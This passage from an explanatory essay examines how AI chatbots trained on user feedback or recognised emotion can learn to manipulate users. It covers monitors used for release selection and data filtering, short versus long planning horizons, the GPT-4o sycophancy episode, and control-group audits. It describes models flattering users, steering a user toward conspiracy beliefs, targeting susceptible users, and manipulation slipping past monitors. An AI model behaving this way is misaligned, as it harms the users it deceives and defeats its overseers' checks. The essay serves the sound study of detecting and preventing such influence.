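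The pressure can return indirectly if developers use the monitor to decide which version to release. Han and colleagues recommend checking their predictor's score before each release, together with other tests. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot are equally good for people, and the recogniser's error for each version has a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring version will score about 1.5 points above the average because of error alone. Choosing releases this way exerts far weaker pressure than training on the score, but it favours the same behaviour, especially if developers repeat it for many generations.

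Filtering training data with a monitor has a similar effect, as the booking experiment showed. Manipulation the filter misses stays in the data and can still earn good ratings. A monitor is more trustworthy if developers treat a bad score as a reason to investigate and use other evidence to decide what to fix. This takes more work and gives up the main attraction of Hibbard's plan, in which recognised happiness would itself teach the machine how to behave.

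### Shorter horizons

An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the benefit comes later. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* in effect uses a short horizon, since it compares several replies to the same message and rewards those that lead to a better emotion in the simulated user's next turn.

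A system with a short horizon ignores delayed harm, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people when they click but later makes them distrust everything the system recommends. A system with a horizon of one step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, even a one-step system will keep him that way. The harmful behaviours that Williams and colleagues found all appeared with horizons of one or two steps. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

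After withdrawing its update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). This should help if people eventually tire of flattery as they do of clickbait. But if some users come to prefer a chatbot that always agrees with them, optimising for long-term satisfaction will reward that change in their preferences.

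### Comparison with people who don't use the system

Developers could also look for changes in people directly by comparing users with similar people who don't have access to the system. This applies Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, which is how far people's judgements differ from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Zhao and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

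A small average effect, however, can include large effects on a few users. Suppose a chatbot changes 2% of its users by a full standard deviation on some measure and has no effect on the rest. The average then moves by 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. If they could identify the susceptible users in advance, they would need only 16 in each group. The simulated therapy experiment suggests that a model can learn to identify such users, so auditors should at least try to do the same.

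It can also be hard to define "doing nothing". A video feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. People without access to the system may still pick up habits and opinions from friends who have it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that people had changed, such as Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist and Diana starting to exercise, without showing which change to prevent. Developers could ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they would welcome, and many might give useful answers. But people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Knowing exactly how happy the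 burger would make her doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow.
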